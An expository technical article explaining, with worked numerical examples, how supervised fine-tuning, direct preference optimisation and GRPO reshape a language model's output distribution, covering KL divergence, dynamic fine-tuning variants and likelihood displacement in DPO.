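# How supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning change a language model's output distribution

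## Output distributions and the three training methods

A large language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Together, these probabilities determine how likely each possible response to a prompt is, and the full set of response probabilities is the model's output distribution. Pretraining on a large corpus produces an initial distribution, which developers then change through further training, known as post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example responses, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are widely used methods for these three types of training. They need different data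 and leave different parts of the distribution undetermined.

### From tokens to whole responses

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model's vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a hundred thousand of them, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). At each position the network outputs one real number per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities the same, because it multiplies each exponential and the sum by the same factor, so only the differences between logits matter.

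If the first logit rises from 2 to 3 and the others stay the same, the probabilities become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The other two tokens each lose more than half their probability, but the ratio between them is still 2.7 to 1.

The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Writing the model as π, the prompt as x and the response as y:

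π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The last factor is the probability of a special token that ends the response, so short and long responses share the total probability of one distribution. The letter π stands for "policy", reinforcement learning's term for a rule that selects actions. Here the action is a response. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. For example, a response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.000027. Researchers therefore mostly work with log-probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied.

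The probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so if training raises one of them, the others must lose the same amount in total. This constraint does not determine how that loss is divided among them. As Aboulalaâ explains, the network compresses the context into a vector and scores each token against it, and contexts with similar continuations end up with nearby vectors. An update made for one response therefore also changes the probabilities of responses outside the training data.

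The distribution over whole responses is too large to list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. Researchers can instead sample from it exactly by drawing tokens one after another from the model's probabilities. Many systems also adjust these probabilities at sampling time. A temperature below 1 favours the likelier tokens, and a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. These adjustments change the outputs without any training, so comparing a model's outputs before and after training means little unless the sampling settings match.

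### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, each treated as a single outcome. Answers A (probability 0.50) and D (0.05) are wrong, and B (0.30) and C (0.15) are right. Always choosing the most likely answer gives A, which is wrong, while sampling from the distribution gives a right answer 45% of the time.

Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the average of −log p over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With base-2 logarithms, the four answers have an entropy of 1.65 bits. The maximum is 2 bits, when all four answers are equally likely, and the minimum is 0, when one answer is certain. Entropy does not measure correctness. Swapping the probabilities of A and B leaves it at 1.65 bits but raises the chance of a right answer from 45% to 65%.

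Fine-tuning can also widen a model's output distribution. Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Cube*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose which variable to split on in hard logic problems, and ran it five times per problem. The entropy of its first choice was between 0.55 and 0.59 bits both before training and after DPO alone. It was 1.93 bits after SFT, and 1.78 after SFT followed by DPO. These results come from one model family, and five runs per problem give only a rough estimate of entropy.

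The other common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For the four answers, pass@1 is 0.45 and pass@5 is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 0.95. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. For a smaller model in the same study, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, as one would expect if extra attempts help only when they differ.

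To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues drew n ≥ k responses per problem and counted the number correct, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n are all wrong. With four responses, one of them correct, the pass@2 estimate is 0.50. Plugging the observed success rate of 0.25 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 0.44, but that shortcut is biased. The formula assumes that the responses are independent draws from the model's output distribution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) shows people violating this assumption by counting the test cases of one program as separate attempts.

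Two models with the same average pass@1 can have very different average pass@5, because the average doesn't show how the chance of success varies between problems. A model with a 0.45 chance of solving each of two problems has an average pass@1 of 0.45 and an average pass@5 of 0.95. A model with a 0.90 chance of solving one problem and no chance of solving the other has the same average pass@1, but its average pass@5 is only 0.50.

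### KL divergence in both directions

Comparing a model before and after training takes a measure of how much two distributions differ. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

The sum runs over all responses. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because the order matters. Let P be the starting model, let Q be a version that mostly avoids A, and let R be a version that gives only right answers:

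| Answer | P (starting model) | Q (A cut back) | R (right answers only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B, right | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.667 |
| C, right | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.333 |
| D, wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

With natural logarithms, KL(P‖Q) is 0.84 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.51. KL(R‖P) is 0.80, the logarithm of 1/0.45, because R multiplies the probability of each right answer by that factor. KL(P‖R) is infinite because A has probability 0.5 under P and zero under R, so the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. A response that R never produces adds nothing to KL(R‖P), because its term has weight zero. *TMPO* (2026) sets out this asymmetry in general form.

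When one distribution is a target and the other is a model in training, KL(target‖model) is called forward KL and is an average over what the target would produce. KL(model‖target) is called reverse KL and is an average over what the model produces. If neither distribution is a target, as when someone measures how far a model has drifted from its starting point, the names are ambiguous and it is safer to write out the order.

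People often describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Suppose the target is R, and the model can only spread its probability evenly over all four answers or always answer B. The even spread has a forward KL of 0.75, while always answering B has an infinite forward KL because it misses C. Minimising forward KL therefore picks the even spread, which covers both right answers but is wrong half the time. Minimising reverse KL picks always answering B, which has a reverse KL of 0.41, with no extra penalty for missing C. The even spread has an infinite reverse KL because it produces answers to which the target gives zero probability. *CoDMD* (2026) proves more generally that if the target mixes several components that do not overlap, and the model can copy only one, minimising reverse KL selects the component with the largest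 share.

All of this depends on the model being unable to match its target. If it can represent R exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same distribution, with B at two thirds and C at one third. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* by fitting models to a target with several peaks. A model limited to a single bell curve showed the textbook behaviour, covering the peaks under forward KL and seeking one of them under reverse KL. A model that could set each outcome's probability separately approximated the whole target well under either divergence.

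Language models are much closer to the flexible case, but training stops after finitely many steps, so the path it takes can affect the result even when two objectives have the same optimum. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) identifies conditions under which, when two outcomes are both far below their target probabilities, a single forward KL step raises their log-probabilities equally, while a single reverse KL step favours the one that is already more likely.

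This vocabulary gets attached to training methods because SFT amounts to minimising a forward KL, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amounts to minimising a reverse KL. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) both derive this. In the experiments in *Retaining by Doing*, SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, although the labels might suggest that SFT preserves what a model could already do and reinforcement learning destroys it. The labels describe a tendency under constraint, so they are not enough on their own to predict a method's effects.

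### What each method needs

SFT trains a model on prompts paired with responses to imitate, raising the log-probability of each response token by token. The responses can come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. To compare SFT with reinforcement learning, Chen, Razin and colleagues built one SFT data set from the outputs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and another from the starting model's own outputs, keeping only correct responses in both. Training on a model's own outputs with the wrong ones removed is a form of SFT called rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

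DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. It measures this change against a reference model, which is a frozen copy, usually of the starting model (*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, 2026). The pairs can come from almost any source. Erata and colleagues, for example, took theirs from a search over possible solver decisions and had a larger model write the accompanying reasoning. In standard DPO, the model generates no text while it trains.

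GRPO needs prompts and a way to score responses, but no example responses. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of responses. Training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. A response's advantage is its score minus that average, usually rescaled. A group of four drawn from the starting model above might be A, A, B and C. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.5, so training makes B and C, the right answers, more likely and A less likely. It doesn't directly change D's probability, because D wasn't sampled, and D will be missing from about four in five such groups.

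GRPO therefore learns from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model as it is being trained. SFT and DPO usually learn from offline data, a fixed set collected before training began. Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning often also use "on-policy" for responses from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. Strictly speaking, those are offline data, because the model changes as soon as training starts. One can also run SFT or DPO on fresh samples from the current model. A comparison between "SFT" and "reinforcement learning" that changes both the objective and the source of the responses cannot show which of them made the difference.

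### Reshaping and reweighting

A common view is that likelihood training (SFT) reshapes a model's output distribution, while preference training (DPO and, by extension, reinforcement learning on rewards) only reweights it. In the example with four answers, SFT on a data set that contains only C would pull the model towards C, whatever it favoured before. Reweighting would look more like the move from P to R, in which the wrong answers become less likely and B stays twice as likely as C.

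In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a political leaning and then tried to train it out. They write that SFT "can reshape" such a leaning, and report that DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they had started. DPO could shift a strong leaning only when the data clearly favoured the opposite one. Erata and colleagues found that DPO alone raised the number of problems their model solved within five attempts from 46 to 47 out of 100, while SFT alone raised it to 51. Their explanation is that DPO "reweights the reference policy toward preferred decisions" without adding abilities the model lacked. This is plausible, but the SFT and DPO runs used different data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the objectives alone.

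In principle, too, the DPO objective does not guarantee "reweighting", if that means that responses outside the training comparisons stay in proportion. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with three possible responses and a single comparison, in which the first beats the second. SFT on the winner has one optimal outcome, which gives the first response probability 1. DPO has many optimal outcomes, including one that gives the first response 0.2, the second 0 and the third 0.8. That outcome puts most of the probability on a response that was never compared with anything.

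## What supervised fine-tuning does to probabilities

SFT has a single optimal outcome on its training prompts because its loss fixes a target probability for every response. The loss goes by two names, cross-entropy and negative log-likelihood. It is the average of −log π(y | x) over the prompts x and demonstrations y in the training data. Because log-probabilities add up across tokens, the loss splits up token by token:

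loss = average over demonstrations of −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

### The data distribution as the target

Lambert derives the link to forward KL by splitting the logarithm of a ratio into two terms. With both averages taken over the training data:

KL(data‖model) = average of log data(y | x) − average of log π(y | x)

KL(data‖model) is the average of log p_data minus the average of log p_model, both taken over the data. The first average is minus the entropy of the data, and the second is minus the SFT loss. The loss therefore equals the entropy plus KL(data‖model). Training cannot change the entropy, so lowering the loss lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the data's exactly.

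The starting model does not appear in this formula. Suppose the demonstrations for the four-answer prompt contain B twice as often as C. The data have an entropy of 0.64 (in natural logarithms) and the starting model has a loss of 1.44. The difference, 0.80, is the divergence KL(R‖P) from the earlier table. Training can reduce this divergence to zero, at which point the model gives B a probability of two thirds and C a probability of one third. A model that began with 97% of its probability on D would have the same ideal end point but start further from it. The ideal model also reproduces the demonstrators' errors and opinions in proportion, so if they split 60–40 on a question, it gives the two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%.

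### What one demonstration changes

If the only demonstration is C, fine-tuning raises C's log-probability, which is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits. Raising C's logit increases the first term at rate 1 and the second at rate p, C's current probability, so the log-probability rises at rate 1 − p. Raising any other answer's logit increases only the second term, so C's log-probability falls at a rate equal to that answer's probability. Each logit therefore moves by the target minus the current probability, where the target is 1 for the demonstrated answer and 0 for the rest. The table shows the first change in each logit and the probabilities after one and five full-size steps.

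| Answer | Starting probability | First change in logit | Probability after 1 step | Probability after 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.328 | 0.075 |
| B, right | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.241 | 0.065 |
| C, right, demonstrated | 0.15 | +0.85 | 0.380 | 0.838 |
| D, wrong | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.051 | 0.022 |

B is right, and it loses probability anyway. The loss contains no information about correctness, only about whether a response matches the demonstration.

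Although D is wrong, its probability rises slightly at first. *SRFT* (2025) describes SFT as lowering the probability of every other token in proportion to its current probability, but strictly this is true only of the logits. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) shows that an answer's probability changes at a rate equal to its current probability times the amount by which its logit change exceeds the probability-weighted average change. Here the average is −0.215, so D's probability rises even though its logit changes by −0.05. The relative probabilities of the undemonstrated answers also change. A starts 1.67 times as likely as B, and after one step it is 1.36 times as likely.

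B loses probability because of the data as much as the objective. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the average change in a logit over a whole data set is the data probability minus the model probability. If B were twice as common as C in the demonstrations, the four logits would change by −0.50, +0.37, +0.18 and −0.05, so those of both right answers, B and C, would rise.

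### A target at every token

Researchers call this training signal dense because every token of every demonstration has its own target, with probability 1 on the token that the demonstrator wrote and 0 on the rest of the vocabulary. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) expresses the loss at each position as the KL divergence from this "one-hot" target to the model's next-token distribution. A demonstration of 500 tokens supplies 500 targets, each of which moves the logits of the entire vocabulary, whereas a score for a finished response is a single number.

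Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a target at every token of a demonstration, but each target applies only after the demonstrator's own earlier tokens. Once the model generates something different, it may reach contexts for which the data contain no target, and its output there depends on how training generalises.

In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) object to such a specific target because the demonstrated token is rarely the only valid continuation. If a demonstrator writes "therefore", the target probability for "so" is zero, just as it is for a mistake. Averaging over many demonstrations corrects this, but only where the data contain the alternatives in similar contexts.

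### Limited data and early stopping

Many data sets contain one demonstration per prompt. The data distribution for that prompt then has probability 1 on a single response, and a flexible enough model trained for long enough would reproduce it word for word. SFT in the limit therefore fits only the responses in the data set, which cover a much narrower range than the demonstrators might have written.

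Models usually stop well short of that, partly because they cannot treat every prompt separately. Suppose one prompt has B as its demonstration, another has C, and the network cannot tell the two prompts apart. Its loss is lowest when it gives B and C half the probability each. The data for each prompt have zero entropy, while the model has an entropy of 0.69, which is also its loss. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) proves that, in general, once training has converged, the model's average entropy on the training data equals its training loss. A model that cannot match its data therefore ends up with higher entropy than the data. This may be part of why SFT widened the output distribution so much in the solver experiment by Erata and colleagues, although the proof covers only models that have converged.

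The stopping point matters just as much, because the same objective on the same data first widens the distribution and then narrows it. In the table above, entropy rises from 1.65 to 1.77 bits after one step, drops to 0.87 after five, and would eventually reach 0. The starting model has no influence on the ideal solution, but it affects every stage before it, and after five steps A is still more likely than B. *InfoSFT* (2026) notes that in practice the learning rate and the stopping time control how far a model moves from its starting point. They also affect forgetting, which *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found to be mild on two of three tasks when the training settings were tuned for old skills as well as new ones.

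### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrote the SFT update as if it were reinforcement learning. A basic policy-gradient method samples responses from the model and moves its parameters along the average of reward × ∇ log π(y | x), where ∇ log π is the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. SFT draws no samples, but multiplying and dividing by π turns its update into the same kind of average:

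SFT update = average over y sampled from π of [1 if y is the demonstration, otherwise 0] × [1 / π(y | x)] × ∇ log π(y | x)

The first bracket acts as a reward for reproducing the demonstration exactly. The second is a weight that grows as the demonstration becomes less likely. If C is the demonstration, the model would sample it 15% of the time, and each success would have a weight of 6.7. If D is the demonstration, the model would sample it 5% of the time, with a weight of 20.

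This weight exactly offsets the rarity of the samples, so the push on the demonstrated token's logit is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. Wu and colleagues argue that the weight produces excessively large updates on unlikely demonstrations, causing instability and overfitting, but "excessively large" is an overstatement at the level of logits. Unlikely tokens do dominate, with a push of 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.10 for a token with probability 0.9. Without the weight, the pushes would be p(1 − p), or about 0.01 and 0.09, and the unlikely token would have little effect.

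Their correction, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability and treats that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. This amounts to maximising the probability of the demonstrated token instead of its log-probability. At any one position, the gradient keeps its direction but becomes smaller. With C as the demonstration, the four logit changes are multiplied by C's probability, 0.15, and become −0.075, −0.045, +0.128 and −0.008. DFT therefore changes how much each token counts relative to the others in the data set. Weighting by the probability of the whole response did not work, because that probability is so small that almost no training signal remains.

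Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model specialised in mathematics, on 100,000 worked solutions. SFT raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, while DFT raised it to 31.6%. With better demonstrations and three passes through the data instead of one, SFT reached 29.2% and DFT 38.2%, so SFT's low score in the first comparison was probably due in part to its data and training length.

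Wu and colleagues also measured the probability of each token in the training set before and after training. SFT raised probabilities generally, mostly those of the least likely tokens, but added few tokens to the group with the highest probabilities. DFT moved more tokens into both the highest and lowest groups. In the lowest group, they found mainly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. DPO and reinforcement learning had a similar but weaker effect, although those runs learned from the model's own responses rather than the demonstrations.

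*Towards On-Policy SFT* (2026) points out that comparing the two methods at the same learning rate can be unfair, because reweighting the loss also changes its overall size. Wu and colleagues tried four learning rates on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and DFT performed better at all of them, so step size alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

DFT does change what the model converges to. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every round of DFT reaches its optimum, each round multiplies the model's next-token probabilities by those of the data and renormalises. With B at two thirds and C at one third in the data, the starting model's 0.30 and 0.15 become 0.80 and 0.20 after one round, 0.89 and 0.11 after two, and eventually 1 and 0, whereas SFT would bring C to one third. This happens because DFT maximises the average probability of a demonstrated answer,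 which is two thirds of B's probability plus one third of C's, and that average is highest when B has all the probability.

Measurements agree with the proof. Hu and colleagues found that DFT sharply reduced entropy and moved the model much further from its starting distribution than SFT did. *PriFT* (2026) also reports more drift after DFT than after SFT, and *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) found that entropy rose mildly after SFT and collapsed after DFT. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Hu and colleagues report that average accuracy over eight attempts rose from 33.7% to 33.9% after SFT and to 35.9% after DFT, while pass@8 fell from 61.1% to 57.5% after SFT and to 49.8% after DFT. On Qwen3-8B-Base, however, DFT beat SFT on both average accuracy (42.1% against 36.4%) and pass@8 (58.5% against 56.3%), and both methods left the model below its starting scores.

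The gain of 2.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model is far smaller than the 15.9 points Wu and colleagues found for the same model. Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, where a starting model with a spread-out distribution makes many mistakes. Hu and colleagues used 0.7 and excluded the least likely tokens. Part of DFT's advantage may therefore come from sharpening the distribution, which lowering the temperature also does without any training. Hu and colleagues also used a tenth of the data and a lower learning rate, so the two studies are not enough to confirm this.

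PriFT avoids this drift by taking the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model. The target is then the data distribution multiplied by the starting distribution. In the example, it stays at 0.80 for B and 0.20 for C throughout training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PriFT scored 38.7% on average and 59.8% on pass@8, ahead of both SFT and DFT.

DFT is poor at teaching facts that the model has not learned. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The analysis by Xie and colleagues explains why. DFT's effective target mixes the demonstrated token with the model's current distribution, and the demonstrated token's share of the mix is its current probability. If that probability is 0.01, the current distribution makes up 99% of the target, so DFT does little to teach facts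 to which the model assigns low probability.

### When log-likelihood wins and when it loses

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested this trade-off with a family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, where p is the probability of the demonstrated token. As α approaches 0, the loss becomes −log p, which is ordinary SFT. At α = 1 it is 1 − p, which is essentially DFT. The push on the demonstrated token's logit is p^α(1 − p), so a larger α shifts the weight towards tokens that are already likely. At α = 10, the push is 0.0005 for a token with probability 0.5 and 0.035 for a token with probability 0.9.

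They sorted tasks by the average probability the starting model assigned to the training tokens. This average was about 0.8 for mathematics, between 0.5 and 0.6 for medical questions, and at most 0.07 for puzzles in which the model must read a word drawn in large letters made of text characters. The table shows one model for each task, with accuracy in percent.

| Task and model | Average token probability before training | Before training | SFT with −log p | SFT with 1 − p |
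|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medical questions, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Drawn words, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The 1 − p loss gave higher scores on mathematics for all four models. On medical questions, the two losses scored within two points of each other. No model trained with 1 − p solved any of the puzzles, while with log-likelihood three models solved about 1% and the fourth solved 35.2%. Log-likelihood also gave higher scores on instructions in seven languages with little training text, including Wolof and Zulu, where LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 16.1% with log-likelihood and 11.5% with 1 − p.

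Unlikely tokens account for most of the difference between the 1 − p loss and ordinary SFT on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.0% with ordinary SFT and 32.8% with the 1 − p loss. When Li and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but skipped every token with a probability below 0.2, it scored 32.0%. Training on only the most likely 10% of tokens also far outperformed ordinary SFT. The model already predicted those tokens almost perfectly, so sharper sampling and a more reliable answer format seem likelier explanations for the improvement than new mathematical knowledge.

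The puzzles show the opposite problem. The 1 − p loss pushes unlikely tokens so weakly that training stalls far from the optimum. After training, the average probability of the demonstrated tokens was 0.32 with 1 − p and 0.65 with log-likelihood, even though minimising 1 − p directly maximises this average. The push from log-likelihood stays close to 1 when p is close to 0, so log-likelihood can move a model to responses the model almost never produced before.

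Li and colleagues also report that, in general instruction tuning, 1 − p performs better relative to log-likelihood as models get larger, with a win rate of 42% at 3 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 57% at 14 billion. In their settings, the learning rate also falls from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ and the batch size from 8 to 2 as the models grow, although they present the test as changing only model size. The trend fits their account, but the test cannot isolate the effect of size.

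Label quality also matters. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Qwen2.5-14B trained on clean labels scored 95.0% with log-likelihood and 93.4% with 1 − p. After Li and colleagues added what they describe as small amounts of label noise, the scores were 27.0% and 91.6%. Forward KL alone does not explain the collapse under log-likelihood, because a model that matched slightly noisy data exactly would repeat the errors only as often as they occur and would still favour the right answer. If the noise really was small, the damage must have arisen during training, where each wrong label changes the model more than a right one does because the model gives it a low probability.

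## What direct preference optimisation does to probabilities

A comparison between two responses carries less information than a demonstration because it records only which response is better, and both might be poor. DPO turns such comparisons into a loss on the model's probabilities. In theory, this loss has an exactly defined target distribution, but typical preference data leave much of it undetermined.

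### The tilted distribution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward r(x, y) scores each response y to a prompt x:

objective = average of r(x, y) over responses sampled from π − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and β is a positive number that sets the cost of moving away from it. Without the second term, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. With it, the objective for each prompt rearranges into:

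objective = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*)

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. It doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. This π* is the tilted distribution, the target in the reverse KL that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises.

Suppose the right answers to the four-answer prompt earn a reward of 1 and the wrong ones 0:

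| Answer | Reference model | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 | Tilted, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wrong | 0.50 | 0.282 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| B, right | 0.30 | 0.460 | 0.572 | 0.667 |
| C, right | 0.15 | 0.230 | 0.286 | 0.333 |
| D, wrong | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.000 |

B stays twice as likely as C in every column because answers with equal rewards get the same multiplier. This is strictly reweighting, so a response that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

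### From rewards to pairs

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues eliminated it by first solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). A reward gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the better response, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gap matters, so the term β log Z(x), which is the same for both responses, cancels. With y_w for the chosen response, y_l for the rejected one, and the model in training in place of π*, the DPO loss is:

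m = β × [log (π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log (π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]

loss = average of −log σ(m) over the pairs

The quantity m is the margin. When training starts from the reference model, every margin is initially 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The formula doesn't require a separate reward model.

Dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that two reward functions produce the same preferences and the same tilted distribution if they differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt. Under mild assumptions, a log-ratio to the reference model can represent every such family of rewards.

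### What the pairs leave open

If 73.1% of people prefer B to A, the loss on that pair is lowest at a margin of 1. With β = 1, the ratio of B's probability to A's must then be e times what it was under the reference model. This fixes the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, but not the probability of either answer. Determining the probabilities of four answers takes three such differences and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1.

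DPO produces the tilted distribution under fairly demanding conditions. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with finite reward gaps, and there must be enough choices per pair to estimate the true percentages accurately. The comparisons must link every response the reference model can produce, directly or through other responses. The model being trained must also be flexible enough to represent the tilted distribution, and training must reach the minimum of the loss.

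Suppose the preference data compare responses A, B and C but never include D, which is wrong. With β = 1, the loss is just as low if D has a probability of 0.9 and A, B and C have probabilities of 0.029, 0.047 and 0.024, because no comparison penalises D.

Typical data sets have only two responses per prompt and one label. The chosen response has therefore won 100% of its comparisons, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap. The loss keeps falling as the margin between the two responses grows, without ever reaching a minimum, so when training stops matters at least as much as β.

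The three-response example from *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* combines both problems. The first response is chosen and the second is rejected, so the loss approaches zero whenever the probability of the second approaches zero and that of the first does not. The reference probabilities are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. At (0.2, 0, 0.8), the chosen response has lost a third of its probability, but the loss is as low as at (0.375, 0, 0.625), which keeps the original ratio between the first and third responses.

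*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the original objective so that the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only responses in the data set. The same substitution still leads to exactly the same DPO loss. But the optimum of the changed objective gives every response in the data set, including the chosen ones, at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the data has a reward at least as high. A model can therefore have a low DPO loss and still make the chosen responses much less likely than the reference model does.

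### One update on one pair

The gradient determines which of the permitted solutions training approaches. Suppose first that every response has its own logit. The normalising sum in the softmax is the same for both responses, so it cancels from the margin and leaves the difference between their logits. A gradient step raises the chosen logit by an amount proportional to βσ(−m), lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

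The table shows full-size DPO steps with β = 1 on a pair in which C is preferred to A, next to SFT on C from the same starting point.

| Answer | Start | DPO, 1 step | DPO, 5 steps | SFT on C, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rejected | 0.50 | 0.337 | 0.155 | 0.075 |
| B, not in the pair | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.065 |
| C, chosen | 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.492 | 0.838 |
| D, not in the pair | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

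DPO moved probability from A to C and left the probabilities of B and D almost unchanged. SFT also removed most of B's probability.

In this setting the probability of the chosen response must rise, because its exponential grows as a share of the total while every other exponential stays the same or shrinks. In the three-response example, such training would move the probabilities toward (1, 0, 0) and never bring them near (0.2, 0, 0.8).

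The conclusion still holds when responses are split into tokens, provided that each context has its own logits. For the tokens that the two responses share before they diverge, the updates cancel out. Where they diverge, the chosen token becomes more likely, and after that point the updates only raise the probabilities of the chosen response's tokens. If the chosen response still becomes less likely, the cause must be shared parameters, which let an update in one context change probabilities in another.

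A general formula covers this case. Let g_w and g_l be the directions in parameter space that raise the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fastest. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so:

change in log π(y_w | x) is proportional to ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The chosen response loses probability when the inner product g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer.

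### Likelihood displacement

This happens a lot. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The chosen responses become less likely on average even as the preference loss falls. Researchers had blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large data sets or the SFT stage before DPO. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained each model on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

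| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

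When "Yes" was preferred over "No", the probability went mostly to variants such as a lower-case "yes". When the two tokens had similar meanings, much of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The drops in probability also appeared in models that had not gone through SFT, so SFT cannot fully explain them.

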